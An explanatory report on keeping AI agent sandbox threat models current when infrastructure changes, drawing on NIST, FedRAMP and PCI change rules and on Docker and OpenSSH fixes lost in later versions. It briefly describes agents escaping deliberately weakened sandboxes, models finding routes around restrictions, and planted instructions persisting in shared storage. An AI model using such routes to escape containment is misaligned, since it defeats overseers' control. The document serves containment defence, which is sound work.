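# Keeping containment threat models current when sandbox infrastructure is upgraded

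## What a containment threat model assumes, and how an upgrade can make it wrong

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command. Developers usually run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the code can read, change or contact. The sandbox is part of containment, the full set of technical limits on what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. The people who build containment work from a threat model, a written account of what could go wrong in a system, who or what could cause it, and which protections they rely on. A threat model describes the system as it was on a particular date. Operators later replace runtimes, add tools, reroute networks and move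 storage, and some of these changes unintentionally make statements in the threat model false.

### What the layers of a sandbox do

Running unvetted code is an old problem. Lecture slides from UT Austin illustrate it with a teacher who grades homework by running it. A student's program could steal the teacher's login keys, rewrite the tests so that every one passes, use up the computing power other grading jobs need, or start a process that keeps running after grading ends. The slides list the same risks for an agent that runs an unfamiliar project's build or tests. Agents also add some uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a set of sandboxing tools in August 2025. In the accompanying post, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, its engineers write that they can hardly predict which tools a model will need, how skilled it will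 be, or whether it will pursue goals its developers did not intend. Their main worry at the time was accidental damage.

Most sandboxes combine several layers. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, other processes and the network, but those processes still share a kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine. Code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it, as METR's *Isolation Levels* explains (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the page documents Hawk, its platform for running tests). Programs use system calls to get services from the kernel, and a system-call filter reduces the risk of a takeover by blocking the calls a workload doesn't need. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox", only a tool for people who build one.

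A virtual machine isolates a workload further by giving it its own kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each agent in a microVM, a small, fast-starting virtual machine that isolates one workload. gVisor is an intermediate option between a container and a microVM. It is a program that answers system calls itself so that they do not go straight to the host's kernel.

A separate layer, egress control, limits which outside addresses a sandbox may contact, often through an allowlist of the only permitted destinations. The last common layer is keeping passwords and keys outside the sandbox. In Hawk, a trusted program outside the sandbox calls the model, and the sandbox holds no key for doing so. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an inventive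 model or an attacker.

### Four questions, and the facts under the answers

Threat modelling has a more or less standard form. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, sets out four questions, whose wording took shape between 2006 and 2014:

- "What are we working on?" calls for a description of the system, often a simple diagram.
- "What can go wrong?" calls for the threats to it, in whatever terms the team finds natural.
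- "What are we going to do about it?" calls for a decision on each threat: reduce the risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to somebody else.
- "Did we do a good job?" has the team look back at whether the work was effective and worth the effort.

People often rephrase the opening question as "what are we building?" Shostack objects to this version because it suggests that a team must analyse the whole system every time, including the finished parts. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, softens the last question to whether the job was "good enough". The group also values "continuous refinement over a single delivery" and wants threat modelling to follow design changes.

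For an agent's sandbox, a team might answer these questions as follows. The team is working on a container that carries out one task and is then removed. The agent could read another customer's files, send data out or damage the host machine. The team will delete the container's files after each task, switch networking off and keep keys outside the container. It will have done a good job if tests confirm all three protections. These answers all depend on facts about the infrastructure: that the deletion covers every disk the container can write to, that networking is actually off, and that the agent's tools run inside the container rather than beside it.

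Those facts can easily change. Inspect, AISI's software for running model tests, generates a configuration that cuts a container off from the network. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, a configuration supplied by the user replaces the generated one rather than extending it, and Docker's default then allows outbound internet access. So an engineer who writes a configuration file only to raise a memory limit, and leaves out the network setting, gives the agent internet access. AISI also warns that Inspect checks the installed Docker version for the features it needs, but not for missing security updates. METR's documentation similarly cautions users not to assume gVisor is running without checking the final settings.

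AISI's toolkit classifies isolation along three axes, and they are a convenient way to sort such assumptions.

- **Tooling** covers which tools the model may use and whether it can execute code. A typical assumption is that the agent has five named tools and that each does its work inside the sandbox.
- **Host** covers whether the model can escape to, or compromise, the machine underneath. Here the assumption might be that the agent's system calls reach gVisor and that no directory of the host is writable.
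- **Network** covers contact with external systems, the internet included, for instance the assumption that the sandbox can reach one package index and nothing else.

A single change can affect more than one axis. Enabling web search changes the tooling, but some model providers run the search on their own servers, which the sandbox's network rules do not govern, so METR advises evaluators to treat enabling it as granting network access. Data that one run leaves in storage for the next is harder to place, because the axes mostly describe what a sandbox can reach at one moment. It probably fits best under the host axis.

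### A shared cache

In an invented example, a team's threat model contains the line "the container keeps nothing between runs". Anthropic uses this design for its claude.ai chat product, where code runs in containers whose files last for one session. The team's runs are slow to start because each one downloads the same software packages, so an engineer attaches a shared disk cache that every container can read and write. The first run fills the cache, and later runs start in a fraction of the time.

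| Assumption in the threat model | After the cache |
|---|---|
| The container's own files disappear when the run ends | Still true |
| The container cannot contact the internet | Still true |
| The system-call filter refuses the same calls as before | Still true |
| The team puts no passwords or keys in the container | Still true |
| Nothing an agent writes survives its run | False: files in the cache survive |
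| Every run starts from the same known files | False: an earlier run may have altered them |
| Two runs cannot pass data to each other | False: the cache connects them, with networking off |
| Deleting the container removes all that the agent left | False: someone must clear the cache too |

How much this matters depends on whose runs share the disk. If they belong to different customers, one customer's data can leak to another. In an evaluation environment (the machines, network and tools people use to test a model), a later run may find an earlier run's answers, and its score then no longer measures what the test was meant to measure. Hostile instructions left on the disk could also keep affecting later runs. Anthropic has the same worry about agents' memory files and mounted folders, where planted instructions load again each time the agent starts.

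A cache does not have to break all four assumptions. In 2020, Amazon raised the package size limit for Lambda, its service for running short programs on demand, from 250 MB to 10 GiB. Lambda could start as many as 15,000 containers a second for one customer, and copying a full package for each was impractical. *On-demand Container Loading in AWS Lambda* (Brooker, Danilov and colleagues, 2023) describes the shared cache that Amazon built. Cached data never changes. A customer's program writes to a separate encrypted layer that belongs to its own microVM, and the machines reject any cached piece that fails an integrity check. The engineers also kept file handling inside the microVM, because sharing that code would have given attackers more to target. In the invented example, the same design would keep every line of the table true, or nearly every line.

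A subtler leak can remain. A customer who measures how fast data loads may be able to infer whether somebody else has already used the same data. Kondrashov, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *SnapShare* that production platforms, including Lambda, therefore share nothing between different customers' memory snapshots (saved copies of a started machine, which mix common software with private data). This leads to a lot of duplication, which made up 43.9% of the non-empty snapshot content in their tests. Their alternative shares a page of memory only if it exactly matches content that the provider has approved, and it cut the cache space needed by 38% compared with an isolated design. It also changes the threat model's assumptions, because the operator now accepts that others might learn that a customer uses some approved piece of software, while everything else stays private.

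Even a careful engineer in the example may well do none of this thinking. The request was about speed. The change removes no rule and loosens no permission labelled as security-related, and the existing tests still pass because the container is still deleted on schedule. The sentence that has become false is in a document that another team owns. Shostack's advice to ask what you are working on does not help much either, because the engineer would answer "the cache" and look for threats to the cache. Shostack acknowledges the objection that some threats appear only when parts combine, but replies that ever larger views of a system leave a team with proportionally less that it can act on. That is a fair point about everyday design work, but it seems weaker for containment, because the property at stake ("nothing survives a run") belongs to the system as a whole rather than to any single part.

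Software can make such a change harder to overlook. Inspect refuses to give a container write access to the host's directories, or to attach externally managed storage, unless the user sets an option with "unsafe" in its name. This check would probably have stopped this cache, or at least required the engineer to set that option. METR documents a side effect of adding storage in Hawk that few people would guess. On installations that use microVMs for the stricter of Hawk's two isolation levels, a sandbox with a storage volume attached runs on gVisor instead, which changes the kernel between the agent and the host. This doesn't happen if the user requested the microVM by name, and when it does happen, a log entry records the reason.

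### Three ways to go out of date

The cache is an example of changed infrastructure. The operator altered the system, so the answer to "what are we working on?" is out of date. The change was at least in a part of the system that the operator controls and keeps records of.

A permitted outside service can also change without any action by the operator, so a review that starts only when the operator's own engineers change something will miss it. Anthropic once thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now recommends treating each entry as a grant of capabilities, because the agent gains whatever the destination can do. If a documentation site on the list adds a form that forwards messages, every sandbox allowed to reach the site may then be able to send messages. Anthropic makes the same point about remote tools, which can change their behavior at any time after a user approves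 them, whereas a locally installed tool stays at the version the user inspected. Narrower rules help only partly. In METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the proxy for named websites admits mainly the kinds of request that normally just fetch data, but METR cautions that this does not limit what a website does when it receives one.

A threat model can also become outdated when the infrastructure and services stay the same but the AI model improves. Its description of the system remains accurate, but its account of what can go wrong does not. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (March 2026) tested whether agents could break out of a fixed set of 18 deliberately weakened environments, and found that success rose with model size and computing budget. A threat model can therefore become outdated even without a new AI model, since raising the limit on how long an agent may work could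 be enough. Anthropic adds that stronger models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. AISI's documentation already tells users not to rely on a container's restricted user account to contain a capable, hostile model.

### Planned upgrades and configuration drift

Infrastructure changes in two ways, and the checks that catch one can miss the other. NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems*, which the US standards agency last updated in 2019, uses the concept of a baseline, a specification that an organisation has formally reviewed and agreed, and may alter only through a change procedure. A planned upgrade changes the baseline deliberately. Somebody requests and approves it on a known date, so there is a natural point at which to do a security impact analysis, which examines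 how a change would affect a system's security before the change is made.

Configuration drift is the gradual departure of a running system from its documented settings. For example, an engineer might open a port by hand during an outage and forget to close it, or a temporary exception might stay in place after it is no longer needed. These changes bypass approval because nobody files a request for them. NIST recommends monitoring, which compares the running system with the baseline to find settings that someone has inadvertently changed.

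Monitoring of that kind would not have caught the shared cache. Once the upgrade is approved, the cache is part of the baseline, so the daily comparison finds no difference even though the threat model is still wrong. Review of proposed changes can catch the cache but misses the forgotten port, which was not in any proposal.

A few changes get past both. The publisher of Inspect's standard container image can point its label at a new version, which changes the software that the configuration file brings in without changing the file itself. AISI's documentation suggests replacing the label with a digest, a fingerprint of the image's exact contents. Each new version then becomes a planned upgrade, but security fixes also have to wait until somebody changes the digest.

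## Rules that require a security review after a change

Governments and payment-card companies have had written rules about system changes for many years. The rules cover which changes need a review, whether it happens before or after the change, and what the reviewers have to test. The same questions come up for agents' sandboxes. The rules usually don't apply to an AI company's internal test systems, but they are detailed examples of how to require a review, and the card industry's rules address a problem very close to containment.

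### NIST: analysis before a change, verification after it

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards, or "controls". US federal agencies must select controls from it, and many companies use it voluntarily. The current revision dates from 2020. In August 2025 NIST issued a minor release on the security and reliability of software updates, but its list of revisions does not include the three controls most relevant here.

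Under configuration change control (CM-3), the organisation decides which types of change to control, reviews each proposed change of those types, and approves or rejects it with "explicit consideration for security and privacy impact analyses". It records the decision and appoints a body, often called a change advisory board, to oversee the process. NIST's optional additions include testing each change before completing it and putting security specialists on the board, because configuration changes can have unintended side effects.

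Whether a change gets reviewed depends largely on the list of controlled changes, which the organisation writes itself. NIST's explanation of CM-3 mentions system upgrades and component settings, so the shared cache from the earlier example should qualify. But a team that listed only firewalls, user accounts and operating systems could attach the cache without review and still be following its own procedure.

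Under CM-4 (impact analysis), people with both technical and security skills analyze how a change would affect security before the change goes live. They read the security plan to learn what each protection has to achieve, and the design documents to learn how it works and how the change might affect it. They also assess whether the change creates risks that call for additional protections.

For the cache, the security plan would contain the line "the container keeps nothing between runs", and the design documents would show that the team achieves this by deleting the container. The cache is outside the container, so deleting the container no longer achieves this. The analysts can find this problem without imagining an attack because they start from the existing protections rather than from the new part.

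CM-4 has two enhancements, which is NIST's word for optional additions to a control. In the first, the team analyses the change in a separate test environment to find flaws and incompatibilities before they affect the working system. In the second, the organisation verifies after the change that the affected controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". For a sandbox with no internet access, an engineer could check these three conditions separately by confirming that the blocking rule is in the configuration, that the rule refuses connections, and that the sandbox cannot reach the internet by any route. If a network upgrade added a second route, the sandbox would pass the first two checks and fail the third.

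NIST's companion baselines are starting sets of controls for federal systems. They include impact analysis for every system, but verification after a change only for systems where a failure would cause moderate or high harm.

The risk assessment (RA-3) is the nearest thing in the catalogue to a threat model. An organisation updates it at an interval it chooses, and also after significant changes to the system, its environment, or other conditions that could affect security. This arguably covers changed infrastructure, changed outside services and more capable models, but RA-3 does not define "significant". The impact analysis in CM-4 applies to changes in general, so it makes sense to do that first and use the result to decide whether the risk assessment needs an update.

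NIST assumes that test systems need more flexibility and working systems need more stability, which fits AI agents badly. For this reason, an enhancement to its control on baselines (CM-2) has organisations keep a separate baseline for development and test systems. This suits ordinary software, because a test machine mostly holds unfinished code and the customers' data is elsewhere. But developers often run a new AI model in an evaluation environment before they know what it can do, and they may deliberately give it dangerous tasks there, so that environment can need stricter control than the working system. NIST also asks organisations to protect test environments in proportion to the risk, so a lab that follows the catalogue can put its evaluation machines under strict change control, but it has to decide to do so.

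### FedRAMP: from permission to notification

FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, used to make providers ask permission before significant changes. In February, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that providers could adopt a notification process instead. It explained that the need for permission had been one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services.

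FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires providers to evaluate every potentially significant change, keep a record that FedRAMP can request, and put the change into one of four categories. The rules took their present form in June. Providers that are already certified must follow them from 1 January 2027, with grace periods after that date.

| Category | Examples from FedRAMP | What it triggers |
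|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, performance tuning, updated firewall rules | No notice |
| Adaptive | A container or operating-system update with known breaking changes; a new model in an approved AI service, with no new exposure of government data | Notice within 10 business days of finishing, with any new risks found |
| Transformative | A move from virtual machines to containers; a new critical supplier; an AI feature that affects government data in a new way | Notices at least 30 and 10 business days before starting, within 5 of finishing and within 5 of completing verification; updated user documentation within 30 of finishing |
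| Certification class change | A move to a different class of certification | A new assessment |

Each notice includes the reason for the change, a copy of the business or security impact analysis, a plan for checking the affected protections, and the name of the person who approved it. Before a transformative change, the provider should also bring in an outside assessor if some security decisions need human judgment. In an emergency, providers may make the change first and supply the notices and assessment afterwards. An October 2026 FedRAMP update explicitly linked the duty to evaluate changes to CM-4.

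FedRAMP distinguishes the categories of change largely by effort and regularity. Staff do routine work as part of their normal duties, without executive approval, while transformative work needs its own budget and project plan. This is a reasonable way to decide which changes to tell a cloud service's customers about, because providers edit firewall rules all the time and an agency would learn little from hearing about each edit.

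FedRAMP's classification works less well for an agent's sandbox, where very small edits can matter most. An engineer who adds one website to an allowlist has only updated a firewall rule under these definitions, so nobody outside the company would hear of it. The shared cache is harder to classify. It looks like performance tuning, which is routine, but FedRAMP reserves the routine category for things a provider does regularly, so a careful provider would probably call a first cache adaptive. Customers would then learn of it up to two working weeks after it went into use. Replacing the model in an approved AI service is also adaptive, because FedRAMP's example depends on whether government data goes anywhere new, even though a more capable model can by itself make a containment threat model outdated.

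Asking people to sort changes by significance is also somewhat circular, because they have to do much of the security analysis to decide whether a change is significant. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, an older guide that the programme is phasing out, uses NIST's definition of a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". An engineer who thinks a change affects only speed will, in good faith, say that it doesn't meet this definition.

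### Payment cards: testing the separation itself

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, covers businesses that handle card data. These businesses often use segmentation, which means separating the systems that hold card data from the rest of their network. Most of the standard then no longer applies to the rest of the network, which saves a lot of work but makes the safety of the card data depend on the separation. An AI lab that relaxes its rules inside a sandbox because the sandbox has no internet access depends on that isolation in much the same way.

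The Council does more than NIST to pin down what a significant change is. At a minimum, a business has to consider six kinds of change:

- new hardware, software or network equipment in the card data environment
- replacements or major upgrades of what is already there
- changes in how card data moves or where the business stores it
- changes to the boundary of the environment or to the scope of the assessment
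- changes to supporting infrastructure, such as directory services, time servers, logging and monitoring
- changes to outside suppliers, or to the services they provide

The business still decides whether a change is significant. But it cannot overlook a logging server just because the server holds no card data. The last item also covers changes that someone else makes. The shared cache would fit at least two of the descriptions if "card data" were replaced with "the agent's data".

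Several duties apply both after a change and on a fixed schedule. The most demanding is a penetration test, in which a skilled tester tries to break in.

| Duty | Regular interval | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for known weaknesses from outside | 3 months | Any significant change |
| Penetration test, from inside and from outside | 12 months | Any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications |
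| Penetration test of segmentation | 12 months, or 6 for service providers | Any change to the segmentation |
| Confirmation of scope: where card data goes and what connects to it | 12 months, or 6 for service providers | Any significant change |

The segmentation test has a stricter trigger than the others because any change to the segmentation requires a new test, even a change the team considers minor. The testers must confirm that the separation is "operational and effective" and that it isolates the card data from everything outside the scope. They may be employees but must be organisationally independent. The Council suggests that they look for machines they can reach from a network that should be cut off, which tests whether the separation works rather than how it is configured.

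The PCI Security Standards Council requires service providers to test segmentation twice as often because it believes their networks are larger and change more, making segmentation more likely to fail. The Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* repeats the point about frequent change. Providers that host several customers must also test the separation between those customers every six months, according to the requirement text reproduced on WithPCI, a website about the standard. Of all the card rules, this one comes closest to requiring a test of whether two agents' runs can reach each other's data.

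Testing on a fixed schedule catches things that the change triggers miss. If an engineer attaches a shared disk and nobody thinks of it as a change to segmentation, the trigger does not fire, but a tester may still find the disk within six or twelve months. The Council says that internal penetration tests help a business discover where its change control failed, because they find systems it did not know about. It also says that a test that finds nothing usually reflects badly on the tester.

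Confirming the scope is a separate exercise that may suit storage problems better. The business traces every flow of card data, including backups, and lists every connection to outside parties. The Council recommends searching for card numbers in places where there should be none, such as error logs and memory dumps. A sandbox operator could search for files from earlier runs in the same way. In the cache example, searching every disk that a new container can read would find the problem even if no one had written a threat model.

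The card rules, as reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.2*, require a business to confirm after a significant change that all applicable requirements hold on the changed systems, and to update its documentation. Service providers must also review their scope after a major reorganisation, such as a merger or a reassignment of security staff. A reorganisation is a sensible trigger for reviewing a containment threat model, since the person who knows why a sandbox has no shared storage may move to another team even though the sandbox hasn't changed.

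Six months is still a long wait for an AI company. An evaluation platform can start thousands of runs in that time, including runs of several new models, so the review intervals make more sense as a backstop than as the main check.

### What AI rules count as a change

AI-specific rules mostly tie reassessment to the model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. They update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined that justification. Examples include further training, access to more tools, more computing power during use, new integrations and serious incidents. For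 their most capable models, they also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The Code covers additional tools and new integrations, which are partly infrastructure, as well as changes to the model's weights. An upgrade that gave a model internet access would probably count too, if the developer knew about it. An accidental loss of isolation is more difficult, because the developer has no grounds for thinking that its justification has failed until somebody checks, and the Code's examples do not include a replaced runtime or a rerouted network as a reason to check.

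California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, leaves more to the companies. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and state in it what would lead them to update it. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law doesn't require the framework to include a commitment to reassess containment after any change to the sandbox, but a company could add one, and it would then have some legal force.

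The companies' own frameworks followed a similar pattern in their 2025 versions. Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, measured as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or when six months of improvements in training and prompting had accumulated. The triggers in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework were meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had the widest trigger. It included significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if they meant that an earlier capability or safeguards report no longer reasonably applied. OpenAI's examples were all deliberate product decisions: allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding major features.

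This focus makes sense because the frameworks are mainly about what a model could help people do, such as build a weapon, and a faster disk does not change that. Containment, however, depends on both the model and the infrastructure. A capability assessment from March may still be accurate in June even if the sandbox that made it safe to run the model has changed twice. The checks that labs adopted after the incidents of summer 2026 address infrastructure more directly.

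In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI that could connect the two kinds of rule. An overlay is a selection of SP 800-53 controls adapted to a particular use, and two of the proposed uses were systems with a single AI agent and systems with several. Because overlays draw on the existing catalogue, they could apply CM-3, CM-4 and RA-3 to agents without any new concept. Their value for containment would depend especially on whether they specify that changes to sandbox runtimes, allowlists and shared storage must be controlled, or let each organisation decide which changes to control, as CM-3 does.

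### Evidence from outages

Engineers have long believed that changes cause most failures. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google staff, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes but does not explain how the figure was calculated. In *Evolve or Die*, Govindan and colleagues (2016) studied more than 100 serious failures in Google's networks and found that many happened while staff or software were carrying out a management operation.

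Public data give a lower figure. Gunawi and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, collected news stories and companies' own reports on 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. Of the causes they could identify, upgrades were the most common at 16%, and configuration problems made up another 10%. They could not establish a cause for more than half of the outages. Some outages classed as software bugs also stem from changes, because bugs often arrive with new releases. Differences in definitions and access to internal records probably explain as much of the gap between 16% and 70% as differences between the services do.

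These numbers support looking at changes first when something breaks. They do not show that reviewing changes prevents failures, and they do not measure the risk of a single change, because they leave out the changes that went well. A company that makes a million changes a year could trace nearly all its outages to changes even if almost every change is harmless.

Outage statistics are also an imperfect guide to containment faults. Users notice an outage within minutes, and engineers then trace it to the latest change. Nobody complains when a sandbox can reach too much, because the agent's work still succeeds, sometimes faster than before. The fault can stay in place until an agent uses it or a tester looks for it, so outage statistics leave out the faults that matter most here. They may also overstate the role of recent changes, because old faults are harder to trace. Repair differs too,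 since reversing a bad update usually ends an outage, but closing a network route does not bring back data that has already left.

### Approval boards and small changes

The best-known research on formal approval comes from DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery that relies mainly on surveys. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people. Respondents whose organisations required outside approval, such as from a change advisory board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. The report found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. It recommended review by colleagues during development, with automated tests to catch problems early.

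The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. DORA sorts organisations partly by how often they release software and how long a change takes to reach users, and an approval board slows both almost by definition. The finding about failed changes is stronger evidence, because boards are meant to prevent failures. But it is still a correlation in survey data, and organisations with fragile systems or a bad history may be more likely to set up boards. A change counts as failed here only if it degraded the service and needed a repair, so the shared cache would count as a success.

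DORA's research gives a reason to doubt that approval alone keeps a sandbox closed, though it doesn't test whether a security impact analysis does. Board members usually don't know the details of a change well, and they see what the requester wrote. In the cache example, that was that runs start slowly and a shared disk would help. A board that received a proper CM-4 analysis would be in a much better position, but most of the benefit would come from the analysis, which a colleague who knows the threat model could have used just as well.

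Requiring approval also weakens security in some ways, because fixes wait in the queue with other changes. Teams that expect a long wait tend to combine many changes into one request, which makes the request harder to analyse. FedRAMP's move to notification reflects a practical judgment that, for most changes, the drawbacks of requiring permission outweighed the benefits. FedRAMP kept the option of requiring providers to get advance approval if problems have put them under a corrective action plan.

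The alternative is to make changes small and test each one automatically. A reviewer can understand a small change, and if a test fails, there is little doubt about the cause. This works for containment only if the tests cover security invariants, which are properties that must stay true through every change, such as "no evaluation machine can reach the internet". Many teams test that permitted actions work but never test that forbidden actions fail. In the cache example, a test of the invariant would write a file in one run and check that a second run could not find it. That test would have failed on the day the cache was added, whatever the engineer thought the change was about.

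Some human review is still useful because automated tests cover only the invariants that somebody has already written down. An upgrade may create a kind of connection that nobody had considered, and several small changes that are harmless individually can open a route when combined. For these cases, it seems reasonable for someone who knows the threat model to analyse a change beforehand if it affects connections across a trust boundary, a line where data or requests pass between parts of a system that the operator trusts to different degrees. Under that rule, ten lines of configuration that attach a shared disk would get a full analysis, while a three-month rewrite of the page that displays results would need only the ordinary tests. FedRAMP's measures of effort would rank these two changes in the opposite order.

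## Docker, 2019 to 2024: a security fix lost in later versions

In the invented shared-cache example, an engineer added something to a sandbox, but an upgrade can also remove something. Docker Engine, a widely used program for building and running containers, lost a security fix between two major versions, and a release restored it only five years later.

### What the plug-ins were for

Docker Engine does most of its work in a background program called the daemon. Users and other software send it requests, for example to start a container or attach a directory to one. Docker's *Access authorization plugin* describes the default access model as all or nothing, meaning anyone who can use the daemon can run any command. That usually includes starting a container with the host machine's own files attached.

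An authorization plug-in narrows that access. The daemon sends the plug-in each request along with the user's name, and the plug-in allows or refuses it. If an operator installs several plug-ins, all of them must allow the request. A company might let its developers start containers but refuse any container that attaches a host directory. An AI lab could apply the same rule to a platform that starts sandboxes on demand, to stop a faulty or compromised part of the platform from giving an agent the host's files. The lab's threat model would then include a line such as "the plug-in checks every request before the daemon acts on it".

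### Five years without the fix

A flaw discovered in 2018 let some requests bypass the plug-in's check. Docker fixed it in Engine 18.09.1, released on 9 January 2019, but the next major version, 19.03.0, came out on 22 July 2019 without the fix, and later versions lacked it too. According to Docker, the flaw was rediscovered in April 2024 and patched on 23 July 2024. The returned flaw received its own number, CVE-2024-41110, in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In its advisory, Docker does not name who rediscovered the flaw or explain how the fix was lost.

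The affected versions run from 19.03.0 to 27.1.0. OSV's *GHSA-v23v-6jw2-98fq* (2024), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists 23.0.15, 25.0.6, 26.1.5 and 27.1.1 as the first repaired releases. It rates the severity at 9.9 out of 10, while Docker put the base likelihood of exploitation at "low". These ratings are compatible because the severity score describes how much damage an attacker could do on a vulnerable system, and the flaw affected only systems where an operator relied on a plug-in to make access decisions.

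Everyone else was unaffected, probably including most users, since Docker Engine can run without a plug-in. Docker Desktop, the version for personal computers, included the faulty engine but had no plug-ins by default, and an attacker would have gained control of only its virtual machine, not the computer itself. All versions of Mirantis Container Runtime, a related commercial product, were unaffected.

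Docker's enterprise edition of 19.03 was not vulnerable, which is odd because Mirantis' *Docker Engine release notes* describe the enterprise engine, as of 18.09, as a superset of the free one, built from the same code. The free edition of 19.03 was vulnerable, so comparing the two might have exposed the problem years earlier.

Three days after the patches, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw, according to the entry that CIRCL, a Luxembourg security centre, republishes. But TechRadar's *Docker finally fixes a critical security flaw* pointed out that nobody knows whether an attacker had found it during the previous five years.

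### Why a prompt upgrade made things worse

Suppose a team installed 18.09.1 in January 2019 and upgraded to 19.03.0 that July. Its plug-in would still load with the same rules and block ordinary forbidden requests. But some requests could now bypass the check, as they could before January, while delaying the upgrade would have kept the protection.

Putting off upgrades still isn't a good policy. Docker's notes for 18.09 end in September 2019, while the 19.03 series kept receiving fixes for other flaws, including one in June 2020 that could let a container redirect some of its host's network traffic. The team was choosing between two versions with different flaws, and it didn't know about one of those flaws.

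Reading the release notes would not have revealed that the fix was missing. In Docker's notes for 18.09.1, the original fix is a single nine-word line with no CVE number and no link. The notes for the sixteen releases from 19.03.0 to 19.03.15 never mention its absence. Docker was willing to disclose open security flaws, and its notes for 19.03.0 list one under known issues, with its CVE number and a workaround. But developers can list only the problems they know about, and release notes mostly record changes to the code. Here the problem was that nobody had added the fix to the 19.03 code.

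Docker lost another protection in the same series but restored it much faster. Version 19.03.3, released on 8 October 2019, dropped the place in the host's firewall where operators add their own rules for container traffic. Docker listed the problem as a known issue and restored the feature nine days later in 19.03.4. This fix probably came faster because operators' firewall scripts stopped working and people complained, whereas the plug-ins kept running with no visible sign of a problem.

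Operators' one defence that required no knowledge of the flaw was to use a plug-in that denied requests by default. Docker's advisory notes that other plug-ins might wrongly approve a request, and its documentation now advises plug-in writers to refuse anything the plug-in cannot confidently evaluate. However, a strict plug-in will sometimes refuse legitimate work, and somebody then has to investigate each refusal.

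### OpenSSH: a fix that a later edit removed

OpenSSH, a standard program for logging in to servers over a network, had a similar failure that became public in the same month as Docker's. A timing fault that its developers had fixed in 2006 returned as CVE-2024-6387, which could let an outsider with no account take full control of a Linux server. Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) attributes the return to a code change in October 2020 that accidentally removed a critical component. According to OpenSSH's security history, the resulting release, 8.5, came out in March 2021.

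| | Docker Engine | OpenSSH |
|---|---|---|
| Original fix | January 2019 | September 2006 |
| How the protection went missing | Later major versions never received the fix | An edit removed part of the fix |
| First release without it | July 2019 | March 2021 |
| Repaired release | July 2024 | July 2024 |
| Length of the gap | 5 years | 3 years and 4 months |
| Who was exposed | Users who relied on plug-ins | Many Linux servers, in the default configuration |

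Qualys, the security company that found the OpenSSH flaw, counted over 14 million potentially vulnerable servers on the internet. But OpenSSH (2024) reported that the attack took an average of six to eight hours of continuous connections in the lab on 32-bit Linux, and that nobody had yet demonstrated it on 64-bit systems.

Ullrich (2024), in *SSH "regreSSHion" Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH*, writes that old vulnerabilities come back fairly regularly in software. One reason is that developers don't add a test along with the fix. Another is that they leave no comment explaining the fix, and a later developer removes a check that looks unnecessary. A comment takes almost no effort to write and might be enough to make that developer ask before removing the check. It would not have helped Docker, because the code for the fix was missing from 19.03, so developers working on that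 version would not have seen the comment.

The OpenSSH release that fixed the timing fault also fixed one more similar to the shared cache problem. Version 9.5 had added a feature to hide the timing of a user's keystrokes from anyone watching the network. A logic error made the feature ineffective and broke a much older protection that disguised when a user was typing a password, so for three versions users who upgraded for the new protection had neither.

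### A permanent test for every fixed flaw

A regression test recreates the conditions of an old fault on each new version and fails if the fault has returned. Docker's flaw is well suited to such a test. The test would send a request that the plug-in should refuse, in the form that used to bypass the check, and confirm that the plug-in refuses it. Once written, it should run in seconds.

A regression test catches a lost fix only if it runs against the new version. If Docker's developers had kept a test next to the fix in the 18.09 code, 19.03 would have lacked both and still passed all its own tests. The test needs to be in the main development branch or in a separate suite that runs against every version.

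The OpenSSH fault is much harder to test for. The attack depends on chance and takes hours, so a short test would usually pass on a vulnerable server. Few projects would accept a test that runs all night and still gives an uncertain answer. An automated rule that blocks a release if the protective code disappears would be quicker, but it would also block some harmless rewrites and wouldn't confirm that the code works.

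Tests can also cover less than developers think. OpenSSH 9.8 fixed a regression test that was supposed to try every method of agreeing on encryption keys but had been trying the same one repeatedly. Developers can catch some of these errors by confirming that each new regression test fails on the old, faulty version.

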